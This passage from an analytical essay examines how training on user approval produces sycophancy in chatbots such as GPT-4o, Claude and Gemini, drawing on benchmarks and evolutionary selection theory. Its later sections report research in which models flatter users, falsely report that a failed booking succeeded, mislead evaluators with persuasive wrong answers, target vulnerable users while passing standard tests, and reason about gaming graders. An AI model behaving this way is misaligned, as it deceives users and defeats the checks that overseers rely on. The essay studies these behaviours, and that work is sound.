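The last check was hands-on testing by experts, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave its users' ratings more weight than its testers' doubts.

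The thumbs signal favored answers that users liked, and the A/B test favored model versions on the same basis. Any bias in users' reactions would therefore affect both, which made the A/B test a poor check on the thumbs signal. The expert testers were the only selector likely to make different mistakes, and OpenAI overruled them.

Choosing among candidates could increase flattery even if training had made it vary randomly among them. The A/B test works like best-of-N sampling, but it selects model versions instead of answers. Suppose there are five candidates, flattery and user ratings both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is only 0.2. The top-rated candidate should then be about 0.23 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If ratings depended only on flattery, the figure would be about 1.16. With a weak correlation, a single release decision has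 a small effect, which chance differences among the available candidates could easily outweigh.

HH's success in the A/B test doesn't show that users preferred it for its flattery. The engineers had also tried to improve its science, coding, intuition and memory. Extra flattery barely affected ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, so users might have preferred HH because of its abilities alone. OpenAI hasn't described a test that changed only the flattery.

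The return-visit result is still informative because the user studies described earlier never observed whether people came back on their own, and HH's users did so more often. This complicates OpenAI's first explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, because a return the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up and it also favored the version the company had to withdraw. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only if the company measured it by something other than how often people come back.

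HH won an A/B test and then provoked an outcry, perhaps because the test averaged over ordinary users, while the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. In the test, a large group that mildly liked HH could have outweighed a small group that hated it. Flattery is also easier to recognize, and so perhaps less welcome, after someone has seen a dozen screenshots of the chatbot praising other people's bad ideas.

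OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned early trials with volunteers for some updates. Like the new sycophancy tests, these measures select mainly against traits that testers can name or at least sense.

### The version that came back

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version of GPT-4o from late March. GG was also sycophantic, and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained about. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI could not keep GG's coding skill without its flattery because both were in the same set of weights. This is a correlated response at the level of versions, although one case doesn't establish that coding skill and flattery reliably go together.

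The problem may have begun before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Because OpenAI didn't release GG until March 27, some of those emails were probably about an earlier version. The company had also released updates because users preferred them, without knowing exactly what had changed. In August 2024, it announced a version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer" and admitted that it didn't yet know how to measure and describe such differences in behavior in detail.

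Schechner and colleagues explain this reliance on preferences. Before GPT-4o's release, versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one on LM Arena, a public voting site also known as Chatbot Arena, it did far better than expected. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

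GG remained the default after the rollback, and ChatGPT kept validating some troubled users through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway. The cases also can't be attributed to GG specifically, since some began before the rollback. OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and devoted more resources to the problem.

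### The demand for warmth after GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". The company said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o at the same time, but reversed that decision within 24 hours after paying customers asked for it back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Concedes GPT-5 Was a Misfire, Bets on GPT-6*.

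OpenAI then came under pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another "code orange", this time over growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers could now choose a chatbot personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

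In December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about competition from Google. He said the top priority was improving the model through "better use of user signals" and that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues point out that such signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, so that ChatGPT can be warmer without becoming overly agreeable.

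OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to developers through its API. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which probably understates demand because the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers. OpenAI also said that feedback from users who liked GPT-4o had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's style could thus influence later models through design choices, whether or not they inherited any of its weights.

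A friendly assistant can still tell users that they are wrong, so warmth isn't the same as sycophancy. The tone of later models also didn't move steadily in one direction. OpenAI's release notes for 2026 describe a more conversational GPT-5.2 in January and a "more measured and grounded" one in February. In March the company cut back on caveats in GPT-5.3, then on teasing phrases that encourage users to keep chatting. These adjustments look more like stabilizing selection, which favors a middle level, than a steady increase in warmth. But the notes describe style and contain no measurements of how often the models agreed with people who were wrong.

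### Selection or accident?

The April 2025 GPT-4o update can look like an ordinary engineering accident. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis preliminary, and withdrew the model four days after the rollout began. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) described the personality as an apparently unintentional result of a series of updates. Nobody has published a comparison of training with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

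A mistake in weighting reward signals can still create directional pressure. Nobody at OpenAI intended to make the model flatter people, but the update rewarded answers that users liked, and users often like agreement. The mistake was letting that pressure outweigh the signal opposing it. If the trait had changed by chance alone, an update with the same mixture of rewards would have been as likely to make GPT-4o blunter as more flattering.

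Altman described both GG and HH as too sycophantic, which suggests that HH wasn't an isolated slip. But these are only two cases, and if each update were equally likely to raise or lower sycophancy, two rises in a row would happen a quarter of the time. OpenAI also hasn't published scores that would confirm two separate rises.

The case does best on the preference test. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses, and users preferred HH in the A/B test. The evidence on dose is weaker. Employees concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but nobody outside the company can compare the effects of different weights. The rollback doesn't count as a reversal, because restoring the old model undoes every change at once, whatever caused it. GPT-5 comes closer, since OpenAI reduced the influence of user feedback and the model became less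 agreeable. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed in many other ways, and by then OpenAI was also working directly against sycophancy.

The quick rollback is weaker evidence than it seems that the sycophancy was an accident. OpenAI removed the version people were mocking and restored one that flattered them less conspicuously, which stayed in use for more than three months until GPT-5 replaced it. Public complaints therefore limited how sycophantic the model could become, but did not return it to its level before the spring updates.

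The failures that become known are the conspicuous ones. A single screenshot can show flattery, and HH produced enough of it to embarrass OpenAI over one weekend. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of the answers, but content flags increased, which it discovered because its automated monitoring happened to track them. An update that slightly changed how readily a model admits its mistakes, or made it slightly less sycophantic, would probably cause no outcry and trigger no alarm, so we can't tell from the list of public incidents how often changes go in each direction.

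## Has sycophancy risen across model releases?

Sycophancy scores have risen and fallen across model releases, with no steady increase. Independent researchers have compared dozens of models by release date and followed one family through three generations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published comparisons of their own models. These scores are a better guide to the trend than public incidents because they include releases nobody complained about.

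### Models from eight companies

To find out whether the chatbot in their experiment was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. There were two messages for each of the experiment's 30 decisions, one from a user leaning each way. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then counted how many considerations in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

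All 54 models raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones, though 35 were less one-sided than the chatbot in the experiment. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the trend has been slightly upward, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as one-sided as the chatbot that the researchers had told to be more flattering. Separate scores for agreement and flattery had no significant trend either.

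One judge scored every model on the same messages, so a change of test or judge can't explain this result. But the test covers only the first reply, so a model that gave balanced advice and then backed down when the user objected would still score well. In 24.4% of cases the judge found no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted these as an even split, which makes models look more alike. A single trend line would also hide a rise at one company that coincided with a fall at another.

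The researchers also could not test withdrawn models. They reached the models through developer interfaces (APIs), and companies eventually remove old models from these. If companies remove their most sycophantic versions first, as OpenAI did in April 2025, sycophancy will look steadier across the remaining models than it was across all releases.

Taken at face value, the flat trend since 2024 counts against a directional pressure that is still moving every company's models the same way. It fits stabilizing selection better, since models would stop becoming more sycophantic once they reached the level users prefer. But the trend would also be flat if approval pressure and counter-selection were about equally strong.

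### Three generations of Gemini

Trends across releases are easier to interpret within a single model family than across a mixture of companies. In *The Granularity Gap*, independent researcher Keough (2026) tested eight of Google's Gemini models from generations 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The 350 prompts invited sycophancy, for instance by building in a false premise, claiming expert authority or demanding praise for the user's intellect. Keough ran each prompt with no added instruction, with a short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement, and with a long instruction to work through several reasoning steps before answering. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored the 8,830 replies from 1 (neutral, or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic validation of a false or harmful premise).

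| Average sycophancy score | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, all three conditions | 1.43 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| All models, no added instruction | 1.90 | 2.64 | 2.01 |
| Flash model only, all three conditions | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.53 |
| Flash model only, demands for praise, no added instruction | 2.77 | 3.66 | 2.64 |

Sycophancy rose in the middle generation and then fell almost back to where it started. The first row understates the rise, because about two thirds of those replies came from models that had instructions to resist flattery or check facts. The mix of models also differs between generations, since generation 2.0 had no large "Pro" model and two of the three models from generation 3.0 are Pro versions. The Flash rows compare one kind of model throughout and still show the rise and fall.

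The increase varied by type of prompt. Averaged over the three conditions, the models became 10 percentage points less likely to refuse or challenge demands for praise between generations 2.0 and 2.5, but slightly more likely to challenge false assumptions about the world. The three Gemini 2.5 models had the highest scores of the eight models on demands for praise, with 2.5 Pro at 4.15. These aren't three independent results, because the models share much of their training, but testing noise seems unlikely to explain why all three scored highest.

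The judge is also one of the models under test, and it gave itself an average score of 1.42, the lowest of the eight. Keough checked for favoritism by having DeepSeek V3, from a different company, score 582 of the replies. In the one batch that covered all three generations, DeepSeek's scores were about half a point lower than Gemini's for each generation (0.56, 0.50 and 0.51). The Gemini judge is therefore stricter but doesn't seem to favor its own generation, so the rise and fall probably don't come from the judge.

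The human check is much weaker. The five raters were the researcher, three family members and one other person, and their severity scores correlated only weakly with the judge's (0.23). The stated margins of error are also too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, because every model received the same 350 prompts. The difference between generations is still clear in a test that accounts for this repetition.

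### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI started measuring sycophancy and training against it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, describes how OpenAI scored the model's responses to conversations representative of real use and used the scores as a reward signal. This is counter-selection, because sycophancy, which users' ratings had been rewarding, now counted against an answer.

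On a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI doesn't explain the scale. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison has no sycophancy score for o3, the reasoning model's predecessor, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning line improved.

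The independent audit mentioned earlier found a similar drop. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarizes its results. Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the audit, simulated 20-turn conversations and had a model rate the intensity of overt praise. The average rating fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5 through the API, and from 1.66 to 0.78 through ChatGPT. The decrease from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore one of the better-supported changes between releases, but it concerns praise and is little evidence of whether the model gives in to users on facts.

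For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back when appropriate, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

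People pushed back on Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and in 9% of those where they didn't. Typical failures were agreeing that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping someone interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

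Anthropic focused on relationship guidance because it produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Researchers identified the ways users pushed back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial scenarios from them. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7, trained partly on this material, was sycophantic about half as often in relationship guidance as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across personal guidance as a whole, although the new scenarios dealt only with relationships.

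That broader improvement looks like a correlated response to counter-selection, in which pressure on relationship advice also changed advice on other subjects. But the company says it can't attribute the improvement to the new data, because many things change between generations and it has no comparison model trained without that data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the next Opus release, measures sycophancy differently. One model conducts about 2,600 test sessions with the new model, and a judge scores the results on several dozen traits, including sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. Anthropic reports a significant improvement over Opus 4.7 on most measures in the honesty group, which includes sycophancy. Early users still complained of "mild sycophancy", but also of excessive argumentativeness on factual claims and, in earlier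 versions, a colder tone. Complaints in both directions give a developer reason to aim for the middle, as in stabilizing selection.

### How a score can change while the model stays the same

Researchers were arguing about how to compare releases before sycophancy became a prominent concern. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. On questions asking whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number on the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the default guess had changed, and neither version was good at telling primes from other numbers.

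Sycophancy tests in which the user is always wrong have the same weakness. A model that disagreed with everybody would get a perfect score, so a better score could mean better judgment or just more disagreement. All of Keough's prompts invited a sycophantic response, so the audit can't distinguish the two. The complaints that Opus 4.8 is argumentative suggest that the difference matters in practice. A fair comparison needs as many users who are right as users who are wrong.

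Changing the judge or scoring rule between generations can create a false trend. DeepSeek's scores were about half a point lower than the Gemini judge's. If Keough had switched to DeepSeek for the last generation, sycophancy would have seemed to fall by about half a point, or about two thirds of the rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 without added instructions. An earlier version of the audit reported that the difference between the two judges had shrunk by generation 3.0, but this false trend came from adding a batch of replies collected later.

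Sycophancy scores may also depend on length. In Keough's data, longer replies tended to get higher scores, either because the judge reacts to length or because praise adds words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adjusts for length on a different test, the health-advice test HealthBench, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Of the five models compared, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it.

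Developers also replace tests as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several new safeguard tests, built because models were nearing top scores on the older ones. OpenAI similarly replaced its test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules, before releasing GPT-5.4. These are good reasons to change a test, but scores from the old and new versions can't form a single series.

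Tests built from an old model's mistakes have a subtler bias, which makes newer models look better by comparison. Suppose that two models each flatter users on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model would have a sycophancy rate of 100% and the newer one a rate of 10%, although they are equally sycophantic. Anthropic compared its models on conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, so some of the improvement in Opus 4.7 could come from this bias. Its size depends on how many of those conversations came from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic doesn't report. The test was also demanding, because the new model had to continue a conversation in which "its" previous replies were already sycophantic.

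Most people use a chatbot through an app or website, but researchers usually test it through an API. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs. They compared app and API responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Most of the differences were toward more sycophancy in the app, with odds ratios of up to 7.56. At that ratio, a sycophancy rate of 20% through the API would correspond to about 65% in the app.

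For DeepSeek, the difference reversed on one measure. The researchers gave the model both sides of the same conflict and counted it as morally sycophantic if it told each party they had done nothing wrong. DeepSeek did this in 82.3% of conflicts through the API and 43% in the app. Someone who tested one release through the API and the next in the app could therefore report that sycophancy had nearly halved even if the model had not changed.

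The app may also combine several models. GPT-5 in ChatGPT uses a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model for each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include which responses users prefer and how often they switch models. So users' approval can keep changing the responses people get in ChatGPT even if neither model's weights change, and a researcher who tested each model through the API wouldn't notice.

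The short instruction in Keough's audit lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the 0.74-point rise between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI says that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in training. Keough's result and OpenAI's claim could both be right, because Keough's instruction told the model to do almost exactly what the judge rewarded, on prompts designed to provoke the problem. Either way, a company can change its system prompt between two releases, or during one, without telling researchers.

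In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. That is more than twice the average difference that opposite rubrics produced in their training experiment. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when that person wasn't the user, whereas a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Giving an assistant a memory could therefore make it more sycophantic for regular users without retraining, and tests that start with an empty conversation would miss the change.

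Sycophancy rates measured in live traffic also depend on what people ask about. Relationships account for 12% of the personal guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample, and 25% of those are sycophantic. The overall rate is 9%, so the rate in the other conversations must be about 6.8%. If the share of conversations about relationships doubled, the overall rate would rise to about 11% with no change in Claude.

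These complications affect Conlon and Schwardmann and Keough less, because each used one set of messages and one intended judge for every model and tested old and new models in the same period. Their comparisons are more reliable than a comparison of numbers from two documents published a year apart, but they apply only to models accessed through APIs with no information about the user.

### Drift, or approval against correction?

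The rise and fall in the Gemini scores could be drift. Google may have chosen each generation's training methods for reasons unrelated to flattery, and the side effects may have raised sycophancy once and lowered it once. The company could also have given more weight to approval, noticed the result, and then trained against it. The scores alone are equally consistent with both explanations. Keough suggests that a general shift in the industry's training methods might explain part of the recovery, but can't confirm what Google changed.

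OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose what they changed. Both trained against sycophancy and then reported less of it. The direction of these changes was predictable from the selector's preference, as the preference test requires. But the evidence is weaker because the companies were reporting on their own success, and a company whose attempt failed would have less reason to write about it. The models may also have improved without this training, because developers choose to act when a trait is unusually bad, and unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

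It would be easier to separate the explanations if a company disclosed, for every release, how heavily it weighted users' ratings and whether it penalized sycophancy. This assumes that the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the ratings when their weight hasn't just risen.

| Release | Weight on users' ratings | Penalty for sycophancy | Expected change if selection is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
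| A | Raised | None | Up |
| B | Unchanged | Added | Down |
| C | Raised again | Kept | Depends on which is stronger |
| D | Unchanged | Removed | Up |

Researchers could write down the last column before looking at any sycophancy scores. If selection were responsible, the scores should usually move as predicted, while under drift they would match no more often than chance. For releases like C, researchers would need the combined reward gap on typical prompts, not just a list of interventions. Three correct predictions would happen by luck one time in eight, so a short record couldn't reliably distinguish selection from drift.

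The record would also be more useful if the company ran one unchanged test, with the same judge, on every release, alongside any newer tests it adopted. It would also need to log changes to system prompts, memory and routing, say which releases began from fresh pre-training, and publish scores for the candidates it rejected. If all the candidates were equally flattering, the cause would lie in training, but if the company had picked the most flattering of five, the release decision would be part of the cause.

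The most informative addition would be a second version of a released model, trained the same way but without the sycophancy penalty. Anthropic says it can't tell how much its relationship data helped because it lacks such a comparison. Training a frontier model twice would be expensive, but a company could train a small model twice or repeat only the final stage of training.

### Why a falling score says little about other traits

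Counter-selection works on faults the developer can detect. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 not to claim it had done things it hadn't, as people had noticed o3 sometimes did. The company gave the model impossible tasks, such as coding without the necessary access, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The deception rate on a coding test was 47% for o3 and 17% for the GPT-5 reasoning model.

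Penalizing one way of pleasing users can make another more common. Suppose a base model flatters the user openly in 30% of its answers, leaves out bad news in 10% and gives a candid correction in 60%. Users rate both kinds of pleasing answer 0.5 points above candor, and the optimization pressure β is 1. The developer can detect open flattery and subtracts 1.5 points for it, but has no test for omissions. The reweighting formula then gives these results.

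| Type of answer | Before training | After training on approval alone | After training on approval with a penalty for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 30% | 39.3% | 12.6% |
| Leaving out bad news | 10% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| Candid correction | 60% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

The developer's test would show flattery falling by more than half, and the penalty would also make the model more candid than before. But omissions would nearly double, rising more than they would have without the penalty, because training shifts probability from flattery to the other answers and users still prefer omissions to candor. With a detector for both behaviors, the developer could reduce both.

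The numbers are invented, and real traits may behave differently. Anthropic's results suggest that training against sycophancy in one area can reduce it in others, which is the opposite of substitution. But those other areas were also personal advice, and the same kind of classifier was used to measure the same behavior in all of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about dispositions that a classifier for frankness wouldn't detect, such as how the model behaves when working alone on a long task.

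Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8's training found one such disposition. The model mentioned graders and hidden tests more often than the company remembered from earlier models. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose, for instance by guessing what a hidden test would check. Honesty scores improved in the same release. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, noted in a review of the draft assessment that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of that tendency.

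## Does training for approval change other, unmeasured dispositions?

Approval training can change traits other than agreement. Researchers have shown this most clearly for traits that help an answer win approval, such as sounding convincing. There is much less evidence about traits that approval training neither rewards nor punishes, which could change only if they are linked to a trait it rewards. A formula from evolutionary biology separates change caused by direct reward from change caused by such a link.

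### Selection on several traits at once

Until the 1980s, field biologists typically measured selection one trait at a time, according to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave them a way to study several traits together. In their framework,

change in all traits = G × β

Here β lists the direct pressure on each trait, meaning how much that trait affects survival or reproduction when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair of traits, which is large if offspring tend to inherit the two together. For two traits, the formula becomes

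change in trait 1 = G₁₁ × β₁ + G₁₂ × β₂

change in trait 2 = G₁₂ × β₁ + G₂₂ × β₂

Suppose trait 1 is how pleasing a model's answers are, and trait 2 is how readily it admits its mistakes during long tasks that nobody watches. If we measure both in standard deviations, G₁₁ and G₂₂ are 1, and G₁₂ is the correlation between the traits. Users' ratings put a pressure of 0.5 on pleasing answers and none on admitting mistakes, because users never see that behavior.

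| Correlation between the traits | Pressure on pleasing answers | Pressure on admitting mistakes | Change in pleasing answers | Change in admitting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | +0.455 | 0 |

When pleasing answers and willingness to admit mistakes are negatively correlated, selecting for the first reduces the second, even though nobody selected against it. The bottom row shows what happens when the developer adds just enough counter-selection to hold the hidden trait constant. This slightly slows the gain in pleasing answers and requires the developer to measure the trait first.

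The direction in which approval training shifts a hidden trait, such as willingness to admit mistakes, depends on the sign of the correlation between that trait and pleasing answers. If the correlation stays negative from release to release, constant pressure toward pleasing answers will keep reducing the model's willingness to admit mistakes. If the sign changes between releases, that willingness will rise in some releases and fall in others.

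Lande and Arnold's method also shows why the overall change in a trait can be misleading. Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them still alive. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) explains that the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes on average, even though direct selection favored large thoraxes (+0.58). Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, and selection against large wings was stronger (−0.74). Similarly, raters could prefer candor, other things being equal, and still produce a less candid model if candid answers tend to be cold and raters dislike coldness.

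The 2023 study that related crowdworkers' choices to 23 features of AI answers estimated the direct pressure on each feature by holding the others constant. This approach is limited to measured traits, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out. The covariance formula described earlier can be applied to any trait, but it can't separate direct selection from indirect.

The two formulas agree for prompts that training covers. Idealized training copies whole answers, so G contains only the variances and covariances among the base model's answers, and G × β equals each trait's covariance with reward. For prompts that never come up in training, G₁₂ depends on how much the two behaviors rely on the same weights, which researchers can find out only by training on one trait and measuring another. The result may also change during training, so researchers can't assume a constant G, as biologists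 usually do when they apply the formula over many generations.

### The tame foxes

The best-known claim of a correlated response comes from the Russian Farm-Fox Experiment. Dimitry Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms and bred the ones that reacted least fearfully to a hand in their cage. In the popular account, he turned wild foxes into friendly ones in ten generations, and they also developed floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats.

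In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them in captivity since the late 1800s. Most of the supposed side effects of tameness had appeared there before Belyaev began. Lord and colleagues argue that a side effect of tameness should appear or become much more common when selection starts, and should be more common in selected than in unselected animals and in tamer individuals. They found no species in which any of the supposed side effects met all three conditions. In the Russian experiment, 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones had patchy coats, but both populations were small enough for drift to produce large differences.

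The critique is disputed. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, rejected the argument that the traits were already there. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the three conditions too restrictive.

The same doubts apply to AI models. A trait found in a model after approval training may have been there already, so researchers need to measure it beforehand and in a comparison model that didn't get the training.

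### Convincing people without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes models better at persuading people that their answers are correct, without improving the answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

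The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards that stood in for human judgment. For the questions, they tried a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's verdicts on such arguments. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people usually checked code by running a few simple tests.

Then 45 people judged the model's outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question or ten for a program, and earned more if they were right. The table shows how much more often they accepted the trained model's outputs as correct, and how often they accepted outputs on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

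| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but it made them better at defending wrong answers. They invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained model's outputs as on the original's, so they hadn't become careless.

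When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This result satisfies the preference test and comes close to a reversal. It is also evidence against the idea that any further training would have had the same effect.

Persuasiveness did not need a link to another trait to grow, because a persuasive wrong answer wins approval directly. In Lande and Arnold's terms, its selection gradient (β) was positive. It was hidden only because nobody compared approval with accuracy. A developer who relied on human ratings would have thought the model was improving.

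### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on feedback closer to ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal. They started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained Meta model, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The simulated users asked for help with travel bookings, political questions, temptations such as drug use, and decisions about whether to try something harmful.

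Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to take the trip. In the conversations about temptation, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.

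The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each user's background contained hints about their character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Averages would hide such a disposition. If 2% of users were gameable and a model encouraged all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful answers would be 2%, and a test on users without the hints that mark someone as gameable could find no problem. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models and often found no increase, even when every simulated user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of the simulated users had been gameable, the scores were the same as before training. Standard sycophancy tests therefore did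 not detect worse behavior that had developed under the same kind of pressure.

The harm consistently spread from the situations that produced it to related topics, and often to quite different tasks. This is a correlated response, although all the tasks involved conversations with users whom the model could please.

The main weakness is that no real users took part. The researchers chose situations in which they expected harm, and they call one of their setups unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't show whether a developer's other rewards would outweigh feedback from so few users.

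Later work has found similar patterns with other simulated audiences. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that when models were trained to win sales, votes and attention on social media, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) extends the question from deception to persuasion by distortion and coercion.

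### Traits outside the score

In the experiments so far, the harmful trait helped the model win approval. To find a correlated response, researchers need to look at traits that raters weren't judging.

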